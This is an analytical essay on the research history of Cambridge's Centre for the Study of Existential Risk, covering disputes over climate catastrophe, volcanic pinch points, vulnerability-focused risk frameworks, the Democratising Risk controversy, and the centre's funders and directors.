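Burgess and colleagues considered 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming a more realistic range for a bad case. In economic models, the resulting damage is roughly 2% to 15% of world output in 2100. Even under pessimistic growth assumptions, most countries would be more than twice as rich per person by then, so people would still be better off than today.

Kemp's team answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. This seems right, because a study of crop yields under very high emissions would add to the count even if it did not cover whether any government would fall. Both sides could therefore be correct, because many papers assume extreme emissions but few trace the consequences as far as the breakdown of a society.

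The critics had the stronger argument on emissions, and Kemp and colleagues conceded that the highest emissions paths "appear unlikely". They replied that the same temperatures could still occur later, or if the climate responds more strongly. The worst case therefore remains possible, but this reply weakens the 2 billion figure, which depends on a specific date and a specific path for emissions and population.

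They also argued that catastrophe does not require very high warming. They divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of society, and how people react. If each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers were independent, the chance of avoiding it in all five would be 0.99^5, or about 95%, leaving about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

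The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% is an assumption, and the calculation works only if failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If several layers had to fail together, for instance high emissions and a fragile society, independent risks of 1% would produce a far smaller number. The example shows how small risks can add up, but it is not evidence that the real risk is near 5%.

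Scholars also debated whether such research is itself dangerous. Burgess and colleagues pointed out that exaggerated fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) worried that people would lose hope and do nothing. They preferred to help communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people find their own solutions, because groups of that size are small enough for trust and large enough to make a difference.

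Kemp's team replied that fear has also done good, giving the example of research on nuclear winter, the cold and dark that could follow a nuclear war, which had strengthened campaigns for disarmament. Their *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) added that studies of hopeful and fearful messages have had mixed results, and that one of the papers the critics had cited found worry to be the best single predictor of support for climate action. These findings offer little evidence for keeping quiet about a real risk. The link with worry doesn't prove that frightening people works, though, because people who already support action may also worry more.

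Kelman, a disaster researcher at University College London, thought much of the programme was old (*Connecting disciplines and decades*, 2022). Specialists in industrial accidents, volcanoes and natural disasters had been writing about rare, terrible events since at least the 1970s, and the article by Kemp's team cited few of them. Kelman also objected that the article took ideas such as tipping points for granted, although some evidence contradicts them. In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), Kemp's team accepted that there was a long history to draw on, but said that little of it dealt with human extinction, and defended the research on tipping points. Kelman's complaint is an old one against generalists, and it applies to much of CSER's work. The centre's researchers often came to conclusions that specialists in another field had held for years, though they sometimes brought them to a larger audience.

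The last exchange was about who should do the assessing. The legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig proposed an independent government science agency, and wanted planners to consider even unpopular measures such as forced relocation. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), Kemp's team agreed that the IPCC was slow but thought other countries would distrust a body that belonged to one government. They rejected planning without public consent and recommended that ordinary citizens deliberate with help from experts. This was consistent with Kemp's earlier criticism of existential risk research as undemocratic.

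### Volcanoes near the world's trade routes

In its early years CSER set volcanoes aside, reasoning that eruptions are no more common now than they used to be. Lara Mani changed this, although according to CSER she joined in January 2020 to find out which ways of communicating global risk are effective. She had a doctorate in geoscience and had developed video games to teach people in the eastern Caribbean about volcanoes.

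In 2021 Mani, Tzachor and the volcanologist Paul Cole published *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* in *Nature Communications*. They argued that human activity near volcanoes had increased the global risk from eruptions, although the volcanoes themselves had not changed. Shipping lanes, undersea cables, air routes and factories are now concentrated in a few places, some of them close to active volcanoes. A moderate eruption near one of these places could do more harm to the world than a much larger one somewhere remote. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace and cost about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was roughly a hundred times larger but cost the world economy far less.

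The paper identified seven of these "pinch points". One is northern Taiwan, where the Tatun volcanoes stand at the edge of Taipei. An eruption could close the port and the airspace, and ash could interrupt power, water and transport over a wider area. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and few factories elsewhere could replace them quickly. Manufacturers of cars, phones and medical equipment on other continents would begin to run short of chips.

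This is a good argument for studying volcanoes and infrastructure together, which volcanologists had little reason to do. It is mainly about location, since a map of pinch points shows where an eruption would be expensive but not how likely one is. A government deciding how much to spend would need to know both.

Mani then turned to larger eruptions. In *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare*, published in *Nature* in 2022, she and Michael Cassidy of the University of Birmingham used evidence from ice cores to put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at about one in six. The last eruption of that size, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed tens of thousands of people nearby and cooled the planet enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the next summer. Cassidy and Mani complained that governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars on asteroid defence but have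 no comparable programme for volcanoes, although asteroids are much less likely to cause a disaster on that scale this century. They called for better ground and satellite monitoring, more research on climate effects, and help for communities at risk. An earlier survey of international rules by CSER researchers had found more gaps than effective policy on super-eruptions.

### Food trade after a catastrophe

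Avin and colleagues had pointed out that a large eruption and a nuclear war could both ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), by Florian Ulrich Jehn and colleagues, including CSER's Constantin Arnscheidt, modelled how such disasters would affect international trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Together, these crops provide about 60% of the calories people eat.

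In one scenario, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Most countries lost between half and all of their imports of these crops, largely because the cold hit the main exporters hard. In the other, an event such as a severe solar storm disabled infrastructure around the world and reduced the total harvest by the same amount as the war. The losses were spread more evenly among countries, and most lost between a quarter and half of their imports.

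The comparison shows that the harm from a harvest failure depends on trade as well as on the size of the failure. People in a country that depends on imports can go hungry because of bad weather in a few exporting countries, even if their own harvest is fairly good. Governments would probably make shortages worse by banning exports, as several did during the food price rises of 2007 and 2008.

### Are these existential risks?

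If an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, little of this research qualifies. Amano's work on birds and Quigley's work on investors are only distantly related to human extinction. An eruption in Taiwan could cause a deep recession, but people recover from recessions. Kemp and colleagues did not estimate the probability that climate change would cause extinction. They defined a global catastrophe as severe disruption to systems such as food together with the loss of a quarter of the population, which would leave about six billion people alive.

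The opposing argument rests on combinations of dangers. Kemp and colleagues call a risk "latent" if it does little harm in good times but becomes deadly after something else has gone wrong. A hotter world with poorer soils might cope well enough until a nuclear war or a pandemic, and then be unable to recover. The Future of Life Institute's *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, an interview with CSER's Beard and Haydn Belfield, likewise covers both whether climate change is an existential threat and how it affects other such threats. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes the more limited argument that a collapse caused by the climate is a risk worth taking seriously, even though nobody can yet quantify it.

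The argument from combinations is reasonable but has no clear limit. Debt, corruption and bad schools also make recovery harder, so the same argument would justify studying most social problems. To justify putting a particular kind of environmental damage on CSER's list, a researcher would have to show that it makes collapse noticeably more likely or recovery noticeably harder. The work on food trade comes closest, because it calculates how much food would still reach each country after a given catastrophe. CSER has produced no comparable estimate for ecosystem collapse, which was Amano's original project.

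## The case for studying vulnerable societies rather than single hazards

Mani and her colleagues argued that a volcano's location can matter more than the size of its eruption. From about 2018, several CSER researchers made a similar argument about catastrophes in general, that the damage depends on the society as well as on the disaster that strikes it. They concluded that a centre like theirs should study what makes societies fragile, and the people with the power to change it.

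### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study earthquakes and floods divided risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure long before CSER was founded. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas applied these terms to existential risk. All three were legal scholars from outside the centre, though they had presented the paper at its first conference in 2016, and Maas later joined the staff.

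A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness in society, such as buildings that would fall down in an earthquake of that strength. Exposure is the contact between the two, which here means that the buildings stand in an earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues multiplied the three:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

If any factor in the formula is zero, the risk is zero. Nobody can prevent earthquakes, but a government can enforce a stricter building code or keep people from settling on a fault line. The formula is little help with a hazard so large that no society could withstand it, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. The paper accepts that only work on the hazard itself would help in such cases.

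They sorted vulnerabilities by how people come to have them, partly using the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

| Type of vulnerability | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human existence itself | People need a constant supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | Failure to act | No working defence against asteroids |
| Active | Careless action | Centralised electricity grids that a solar storm could disable |
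| Intentional | A deliberate choice | Nuclear missiles that are ready to launch on a warning from fallible sensors |

Governments can do little about the first type. They have chosen the last because a force that can launch within minutes deters an enemy, although it can also launch by mistake.

In a "boring apocalypse", a society might weaken over generations through overfishing, distrust of officials and dependence on a few crops, until a fairly small shock destroyed it. "Governing Boring Apocalypses" also warns that easy technical fixes could make governments complacent. A government that pays for faster vaccine production may decide that it has dealt with pandemics, and do nothing about the people who would refuse the vaccine.

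The earthquake example fits many of CSER's subjects badly, because most of the dangers the centre studies come from within society. Suppose a company releases an unsafe AI system because a rival is about to release one. The system is a hazard, and the competition is a vulnerability that helped to cause it. A formula that multiplies separate factors leaves out that causal link.

CSER nevertheless adopted the approach. In January 2021 Avin and colleagues told a parliamentary committee that concentrating on individual hazards was "dangerously simplistic". They preferred to ask how heat or rising seas would add to food shortages, wars and other dangers, and saw little value in debating whether either could be an extreme risk alone. They also said that divided and misinformed democracies have difficulty agreeing on what to do, a weakness that would matter in almost any crisis.

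### The techno-utopian approach

Later that year Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI in Oxford, and CSER's Luke Kemp turned the argument on their own field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argued that existential risk research had grown out of an unusual set of moral beliefs, which they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines three positions:

- transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable for people to develop into beings with longer, richer and more intelligent lives;
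- total utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the most well-being in total, so that adding happy people makes the world better;
- strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best effects on the far future.

These beliefs influenced Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He linked that potential to "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. By this standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp thought few people would agree.

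Calculations about very large future populations have equally strange results. In one that the paper takes from Bostrom, there is a 1% chance that 10^54 people will exist, so the expected number is 10^52. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, would then be worth 10^32 lives. Only about 8 billion people are alive today, so almost any sacrifice of theirs could look justified. The method also gives great weight to very improbable dangers if enough future people are at stake. The paper suggests ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility.

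They argued that a small group should not rely on one unpopular moral view when making recommendations for everybody, though they did not claim that such a view must be false. They cited a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They also pointed to the field's dependence on rich donors such as Tallinn, a founder of Kemp's own centre.

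### Separating ethics from the study of risk

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had tried to avoid the problem by defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's "long-term potential" without saying what that potential was. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what future it wanted. Cremer and Kemp objected that nobody can protect a potential without knowing what it includes. Most people would want to prevent an asteroid strike, but they disagree about whether an end to technological progress would be a disaster.

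They therefore proposed to separate four subjects:

- whether human extinction would be bad, and why;
- which kinds of society are better than others, now and in the far future;
- what could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely it is;
- what could cause human extinction, and how likely it is.

The first two questions are ethical, and the last two are mostly scientific. If the two kinds are kept separate, a Catholic and a transhumanist could agree on the chance that a nuclear war would ruin harvests, even if they disagreed about settling other planets. Separating them would also prevent some mistakes. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although his definition includes outcomes that people would survive.

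The separation can't be complete, because someone still has to decide which deaths and losses count as a catastrophe. The authors accepted that risk analysis would always depend partly on values. But their proposal would let readers see where those values enter, which is harder when the definition of the risk already contains them.

Cremer and Kemp followed Liu, Lauta and Maas in criticising how the field studied danger. They argued that researchers should have asked how much climate change raises the chance of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses, rather than whether it could kill everyone. They also said that researchers seldom considered stopping a dangerous technology. Many researchers preferred "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down risky ones. Cremer and Kemp doubted that this would be easier than a ban.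 As evidence that bans can work, they cited the 1976 treaty against changing the weather for military purposes, which seems to have discouraged further research.

### When the remedy is the danger

Efforts to prevent a catastrophe can also cause harm, which the paper called "response risk". Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they later keep. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions became part of the basis for mass surveillance. Fear of sudden nuclear war had earlier led the country to give its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Governments could use a threat of extinction to justify even greater powers.

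Cremer and Kemp's main example was Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom considered what governments would have to do if some future invention made it easy for individuals to destroy civilisation. One possible answer was for everybody to wear a device with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in the police. Cremer and Kemp argued against excusing this as a thought experiment, because Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications and had promoted it to a wide audience.

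Their own proposals conflict a little here. A worldwide ban on a technology needs enforcement, and enforcing a ban on something as easy to hide as a small biology laboratory could require a lot of surveillance. The weather treaty was an easier case because few governments wanted the weapon and an army could hardly have used it in secret for long.

To reduce response risk, they wanted citizens' assemblies to examine the field's policy recommendations and a wider public to approve them. They also wanted researchers from more countries, disciplines and social backgrounds. They argued that democracies avoid famines and fight fewer wars, and that voters are unlikely to accept a large risk of their own deaths. They also cited the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of better individual problem-solvers. That result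 assumes that everyone in the group wants the same thing and will recognise a better answer. It therefore supports mixing disciplines to estimate a risk, but is less useful for choosing between futures, because people want different things, as they had stressed themselves.

### Replies to the paper

Some early readers denied that a techno-utopian approach existed, or that it was dominant. The paper had called it an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single thinker has to match. Citation counts also gave some evidence of its influence. By May 2021 Bostrom's two main papers on the subject had 1,046 citations between them, while *Governing Boring Apocalypses* had 24, though Bostrom's had been out for much longer.

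The account describes the field's most famous books fairly convincingly, but it fits CSER much less well. Few of the researchers who count waterbirds or study outbreaks aim to spread happy minds across the galaxy, and CSER had always included a temporary collapse of civilisation among its subjects. The field's supposed reluctance to stop technology has not lasted. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations whose wealthy donors the paper lists, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

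A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rubi, complained that the paper made assertions about too many subjects and ignored obvious counterarguments, including the case for differential technological development. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to list open questions, as a research agenda does, and that a narrower paper could not have criticised the approach as a whole. They said Ó hÉigeartaigh had also advised a narrower focus and called a draft polemical. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he was on leave, had not read the final version and imagined it was much improved.

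Rubi's complaint has some merit. The paper repeatedly calls it "unclear" why anyone would prefer differential development to a ban, but the usual reason is well known. A country that stops work on a useful technology may fall behind one that continues. That may be a bad reason, but the paper should have explained why.

Critics also asked how a democratic process would represent people who have not been born. Today's voters could leave a ruined climate or an unsafe technology to future people, who would have no vote on it. CSER's earlier work on this problem included a 2018 paper by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan on representing future generations in British policymaking, and a proposal for a cross-party group in Parliament to speak for them. Such a group can draw attention to future people's interests, but its members still answer to present voters.

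The most practical objection is that a donor with a million pounds has to choose what to fund, and a list of hazards ranked by danger gives them a place to start. In principle, the study of vulnerability can do this too. Suppose that each of two disasters has a 1% chance of happening this century, and that either would have a 50% chance of breaking the food system. The chance of worldwide famine is then about 1%. Preventing one disaster would halve it, and so would making the food system half as likely to break. With three such disasters, the stronger food system would still halve the chance of famine, while preventing one disaster would reduce it by only a third.

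A weakness that many hazards share can therefore deserve more money than any single hazard. But the calculation needs estimates for each disaster as well as for the food system, so it requires more guesswork than ranking hazards. Cremer and Kemp asked for a repeatable way to set priorities, based on better evidence, but did not provide one. They were also wary of ranking AI above better-documented dangers such as climate change. However, data on a new technology generally arrive late, so a centre that waited for them would often start work after the best time to act.

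### The dispute over publication

Cremer and Kemp published the 28th version of the paper, after more than twenty people had reviewed it. In an accompanying forum post, they wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the work. They said that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. These scholars had warned that criticizing leading figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not name them, and said they did not know whether the fear was justified.

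Several people involved in funding said it was not. William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, was sorry to hear about the pressure and offered to help pay for further criticism. Another commenter wrote that anyone who had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The manager of EA Funds, which makes grants within effective altruism, was also interested in paying for critical work.

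These statements are compatible with Cremer and Kemp's account. Researchers may have feared a punishment that no funder intended, and that fear would have been enough to discourage criticism. A public promise also does not show how a funder would judge an application in private. CSER did not disown the paper afterwards. Beard and Hobson made it the second chapter of their 2024 anthology, and their summary repeats its criticisms without softening them.

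### Two new research streams

In early 2020, CSER listed four research areas, which did not include systemic risk or justice. By January 2021, it was describing both to Parliament as themes that ran through all its work. Both later became research streams, and CSER's *Events* web page, from 2024 or later, lists them as "Global Systemic Risk" and "Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk". The centre has announced no start date or single leader for either stream, so they probably grew out of existing work.

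According to CSER's *Global Systemic Risk*, people who study global catastrophe seldom consider how risks interact, while people who study systemic risk seldom consider the worst outcomes. CSER counts some earlier work as part of this research stream, including Mani's map of volcanoes near trade routes and research on how climate change could lead to catastrophe. In newer work, Constantin Arnscheidt contributed to a research plan on "polycrisis", the entanglement of several crises.

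Much of the stream's effort goes into advising international bodies. CSER contributed to a report for the United Nations disaster-risk office, and is working with the G20 group of large economies on what should follow the current international agreement on disasters after 2030. The UN report, dated to 2023 by Existential Crunch, examines which hazards could grow into global catastrophes when they meet particular vulnerabilities and exposures. Disaster officials had used these terms for decades, so the report's shared vocabulary with *Governing Boring Apocalypses* does not show that they learned it from Cambridge. The attention to extinction was newer. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, May 2025) reviewed the subject with help from staff at the UN disaster office and the International Science Council.

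Kennedy Mbeva, a specialist in international relations who contributed to CSER's work on governance, co-wrote a 2023 book on Africa's right to development in a world that has to limit its emissions. The problem also matters to the justice stream, because some poor countries still need fossil fuels to provide basic energy. A climate policy that ignores this would protect people from one danger by keeping them exposed to others.

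On its page about justice, CSER argues that injustice contributes to all three parts of the risk formula. It helps cause hazards such as climate change and war, and it leaves poor people more exposed and less able to cope. It also slows recovery, which is the subject of Beard and Weitzdörfer's book *Double Debt Disaster*. The title recalls families who lose a house in a disaster, still owe money on it, and have to borrow again to rebuild.

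The same page describes the European colonisation of the Americas as a global catastrophe that has already happened. It may have killed more than 80% of the indigenous population and brought down several civilisations. CSER adds that Cambridge owes some of its privilege to that history. The example shows how the death toll depends on what people do after the first shock, since conquest and forced labour made the epidemics worse.

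The stream's publications are more conventional than its statement of purpose. Jones worked on at least five of them, mostly reports on how governments support fossil fuel production. Jephcott and colleagues studied displacement after disasters and the spread of animal diseases in Sindh, Pakistan. The list also includes the 2015 Vatican report, which predates the stream. This work provides good evidence that poverty makes particular disasters worse. It does not yet show how much a fairer world would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, or which injustice a government should tackle first to reduce that chance.

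### Who would protect humanity?

*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) addressed the danger of emergency powers. Hobson was at CSER, and Corry, a former visitor there, was at Leeds. They were responding to Nathan Sears, a political scientist who had proposed in 2020 that governments treat human survival as a security problem. Sears drew on securitisation theory, which explains how leaders win support for exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. Leaders usually do this for a nation, but Sears wanted them to do it for the whole species.

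Hobson and Corry pointed out that governments claiming to act for humanity or civilisation have often left some people out, as colonial powers did when they called others savages. They also saw a difficulty in the change from threats to risks. A threat is direct and close, such as an army at the border, and the emergency ends when the army leaves, but a risk is only a possibility of future harm, so measures against it might never end. And since there is no world government, powerful states would probably decide what humanity needed. This could create a "global security elite" that served its own interests.

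Their warning is sensible, but they offer little guidance for an emergency. If a laboratory released a deadly engineered virus, officials would have to act before anyone had settled who speaks for humanity. For climate risk, Kemp, Xu and colleagues proposed involving citizens beforehand.

### Kemp on collapse

Liu, Lauta and Maas had recommended studying how past civilisations fell. Kemp did this in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse over about 5,000 years. He uses "Goliaths" for states and empires in which a few people dominate the rest and take much of what they produce. They arose where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. In his account, inequality gradually weakens such societies, as elites compete for wealth and ordinary people have less reason to defend the system. A drought or an invasion that a healthier society would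 have survived then brings them down.

Kemp also argues that collapse was often less terrible for ordinary people than for their rulers, since they no longer had to pay taxes to an empire and could go back to farming. He does not expect this to be true of a modern collapse, because most people today can't feed themselves without long supply chains and some of the states that might fall have nuclear weapons. His remedies are political, including much more direct democracy and limits on personal wealth.

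Researchers who study vulnerability need history because it is their only source of many actual failures to compare. But the evidence has gaps. Literate elites wrote most of the surviving records, and archaeologists often disagree about whether a society collapsed or merely changed. Inequality may be a result of decline as well as a cause. Even a firm pattern among ancient kingdoms might not hold for a world economy, since there has been only one.

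### Kemp and the founders

Kemp shares the founders' fear that a few people will hold the power to destroy. The founders were partly worried about small groups that might soon be able to make a weapon. Kemp and Cremer point instead to armies, large technology companies and powerful states, which already make most of the dangerous things and control the means of surveillance.

The two views lead to different choices of ally. CSER's original plan depended on close links with technologists and policymakers, and a technologist helped fund its launch. If such people are part of the problem, a centre that relies on their goodwill will find it hard to say so, as the trouble over *Democratising Risk* suggests. But a centre that kept its distance would know less about what technologists were building.

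The critics otherwise kept to the original plan. They agreed that human-made dangers were more urgent than natural ones, and they went further than the founders in arguing against studying each danger in isolation. They did not want to stop research on hazards. A government trying to prevent an epidemic would still need a virologist to explain what the virus could do, and someone like Jephcott to find out why nobody had noticed the first cases.

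## Directors, later funders and the move into a larger institute

Cremer and Kemp thought that existential risk research depended too heavily on a few rich donors. CSER's later history offers some evidence about this, because its leaders and funders both changed several times after 2015. If either group set the agenda, the research should have changed when that group changed.

| Director | In post | Background | What happened in that time |
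|---|---|---|---|
| Huw Price (academic director) | By autumn 2015; became head of CFI in October 2016 | Philosophy | First research programme; plan for CFI |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (executive director) | 2015–2019 | Research management, AI policy | Growth from one researcher to a full team |
| Catherine Rhodes (executive director) | 2019–2021 | Governance of biotechnology | Work on COVID-19; new AI researchers |
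| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (interim director) | 2021–2023 | AI policy | Prominent papers on climate and volcanoes |
| Matthew Connelly | July 2023 to early 2025 | History | Move into ITH; plans for a master's degree |
| S. M. Amadae | From March 2025 | Political science | Course on nuclear weapons |

Price had the most freedom to choose research subjects because he started before CSER had any researchers, and its first programme therefore included a lot of philosophy. Later directors inherited staff whose grants already committed them to particular subjects.

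Rhodes had managed the centre's academic projects for three years before she took over. According to CSER's *Catherine Rhodes*, her doctorate was part of a project to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2020 CSER did much more work on disease. Rhodes, Sutherland and many colleagues listed ways to slow the spread of the coronavirus without drugs or vaccines, partly to help governments plan the end of lockdowns. This is weak evidence that her background moved CSER towards biology, because almost any director would have taken up the pandemic that year, and CSER also hired three AI researchers the same summer.

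Ó hÉigeartaigh returned as interim director in 2021, when he was already running AI:FAR. The Future of Life Institute, a supporter of CSER, picked out "Climate Endgame" and the *Nature* article on huge volcanic eruptions from the centre's 2022 papers in *University of Cambridge* (2023). Neither was about AI, although a turn towards AI would have matched Ó hÉigeartaigh's own interests. CSER produced 24 publications in 2022 and advised governments and international bodies on pandemic preparedness, the nuclear dangers of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and AI. The researchers seem to have chosen most of their subjects themselves, within the limits of their grants.

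In 2021 CSER advertised for a deputy director to take over the daily running of the centre, and by January 2025 Jessica Bland held that post. Rees and Tallinn were still on the advisory board then, along with Sutherland and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary.

### Money for the centre and money for projects

CSER's second grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a specific programme and ended in November 2022. The centre also needed money it could spend on a director, an administrator or a new idea. Ó hÉigeartaigh had found that kind of money hard to raise in 2016.

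One source of funding was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with about $2 million that had come from Tallinn through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a Californian charity that helps university research groups. Together, the fund's published list and the Future of Life Institute's announcement show the following grants.

| Year | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
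| 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $40,000 and $50,000 | General support for CSER |
| 2020 | Tallinn | $20,000 | Collaboration between BERI and CSER |
| 2021 | Tallinn | $145,000 | General support for CSER |
| 2021 | Tallinn | $37,000 | Collaboration between BERI and CSER |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 | CSER, including its director's post |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $280,000 | AI:FAR |
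| 2024 | Tallinn | $16,000 | Haydn Belfield's studies on governing dangerous technologies |

The fund's three grants for the centre as a whole total $235,000, less than AI:FAR received in the 2024 round alone. The fund lists no general grant to CSER after 2021, although it has grown a great deal and expected to distribute $63.64 million through its main round in 2026. It still supports university centres, and in 2026 it recommended $329,000 for the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago. The list includes only successful applicants, so CSER may not have applied.

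These amounts are a poor guide to Tallinn's own opinion of CSER. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), six assessors estimated how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and the donors decided how much weight to give each assessor. The method favours applicants that excite at least one assessor over those that everybody quite likes, so a grant can reflect one person's enthusiasm. However, any assessor could veto the group's endorsement, and the donors could adjust the final sums. The fund also warned that some of the recommended grants might never be paid.

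The difference between general and project money matters because a fixed-term post usually ends with its grant. CSER's *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate in Public Policy for Global Risk (Fixed Term)* (2019) advertised a job with funding until 30 November 2022, the day the second Templeton grant ended. CSER had about 30 staff in the summer of 2021, according to its *Deputy Director (Fixed Term, 3 years)* (2021), but listed only 18 full-time staff in January 2025. Although the two counts may not be fully comparable, CSER listed Kemp, Quigley and Amano as former staff by then, and they had done most of its best-known environmental research.

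Funding therefore affected the agenda partly by limiting which researchers could stay. If a donor paid for AI research but not for ecology, the ecology work would end without the donor asking anyone to drop it, because the ecologist's contract would run out and nobody would replace him.

CSER also takes part in larger public projects. It has advertised a post on Evidence Exchange, a programme paid for by UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder (University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)*). This post is also fixed-term, so it gives the centre work and colleagues but little security.

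### A historian as director

On 1 July 2022 CSER (2022) advertised for a director. The post had funding for five years, and CSER expected to extend it through its own fundraising. The centre then had 25 researchers, in subjects from geology to law. The director would lead the research, raise money and "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

The Future of Life Institute published its $1 million grant a year later, on 5 July 2023. The funder said that its support over the previous year had paid for the full five-year post, and that CSER could not otherwise have recruited a director. It had probably promised at least some of the money by the time the advertisement appeared. Spread over five years, the grant would come to $200,000 a year, though the funder's summary doesn't show how the money was split between the director and other work.

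The successful candidate was Matthew Connelly, a professor of international and global history at Columbia University in New York. According to CSER's (2023) announcement of his appointment, he had run a research programme from 2009 to 2013 on past and future dangers to the whole planet, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. He also led History Lab, which uses data science to study government secrecy, and had helped the Department of Homeland Security forecast long-range threats to American infrastructure.

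Connelly's earlier books are closely relevant to the arguments inside CSER. *Fatal Misconception* (2008) is a critical history of the campaign to stop the "population explosion", a campaign that Burgess and colleagues later used as their example of the harm exaggerated fears can do. *The Declassification Engine* (2023) argues that America's system of official secrecy can't be trusted to protect the information that is actually dangerous. Connelly therefore knew from his own research that governments could misjudge a catastrophe or use one as an excuse.

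He told the university that he was planning a history of the end of the world, arranged around four horsemen of the apocalypse: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, and movements that welcome the end of the world. AI, which was not one of the four, interested him partly as a case of secrecy. He thought people developing AI could learn from the history of the early nuclear programmes if less of it were still classified. He also considered using machine learning on declassified documents to test whether millions of harmless-looking fragments could reveal a larger secret.

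Money from the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its work on AI, helped to bring a historian with a wide range of interests to CSER, rather than the AI specialist one might have expected. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that AI donors used their money to steer CSER towards AI, though the funder did not make the appointment itself.

Connelly had little time to change the research. On 9 September 2024, about fourteen months after he started at CSER, Columbia announced his appointment to a three-year term as Vice Dean for AI Initiatives. The job has little to do with human extinction. Columbia University's *Arts and Sciences Announces Two New Faculty Leadership Roles in AI* (2024) describes new undergraduate courses, advice on AI policy for higher education, and the question of how AI companies use academics' work to train their models. His departure is therefore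 weak evidence that CSER's leadership was turning towards AI. He had also used machine learning in historical research for years and had spent most of his career at Columbia.

Columbia's announcement came at an awkward time for CSER, which was recruiting two assistant professors for a new degree and telling applicants to send their questions to Connelly. Applications closed on 29 September, twenty days after the announcement. A month later, Cambridge advertised Connelly's job.

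CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered a very different post from the one he had taken. It would initially last one year, starting on or soon after 13 January 2025, and the new director could be on loan from another institution and work part-time. CSER said the year would give it time to argue for a permanent directorship, which would depend on the success of its master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience, whose first students were due in October 2025.

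The centre had little evidence to support a permanent post, because a year from January 2025 would end in January 2026, when the first students would have completed only one term. Nobody would have graduated, so anyone deciding on the post by then would have had to rely on the number of applicants.

The cut to a one-year term is also odd, because the post had five years of funding and its first holder had served about eighteen months. The remaining money may have been tied to Connelly personally, or the university may have wanted a short appointment before committing to a longer one. The advertisement doesn't mention the earlier funding. Connelly stayed on CSER's advisory board.

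### Three centres in one institute

On 21 November 2023, four months after Connelly arrived, Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which brought together CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. This was the largest change to CSER's position within the university. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI develops AI systems as well as studying them. One of its doctoral students, for example, was improving software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes.

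The university and CSER gave rather different accounts of the institute's purpose. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* describes the aim as making sure that people use new technologies for the good of humankind. Stephen Cave, CFI's former executive director and the first director of ITH, argued that the last industrial revolution made people richer and more numerous, but also fuelled fascism, communism and colonial expansion, and produced the greenhouse gases that now threaten the biosphere. He wanted researchers to consider the worst outcomes of the next technologies in advance, so that governments would not end up regulating systems that were already obsolete.

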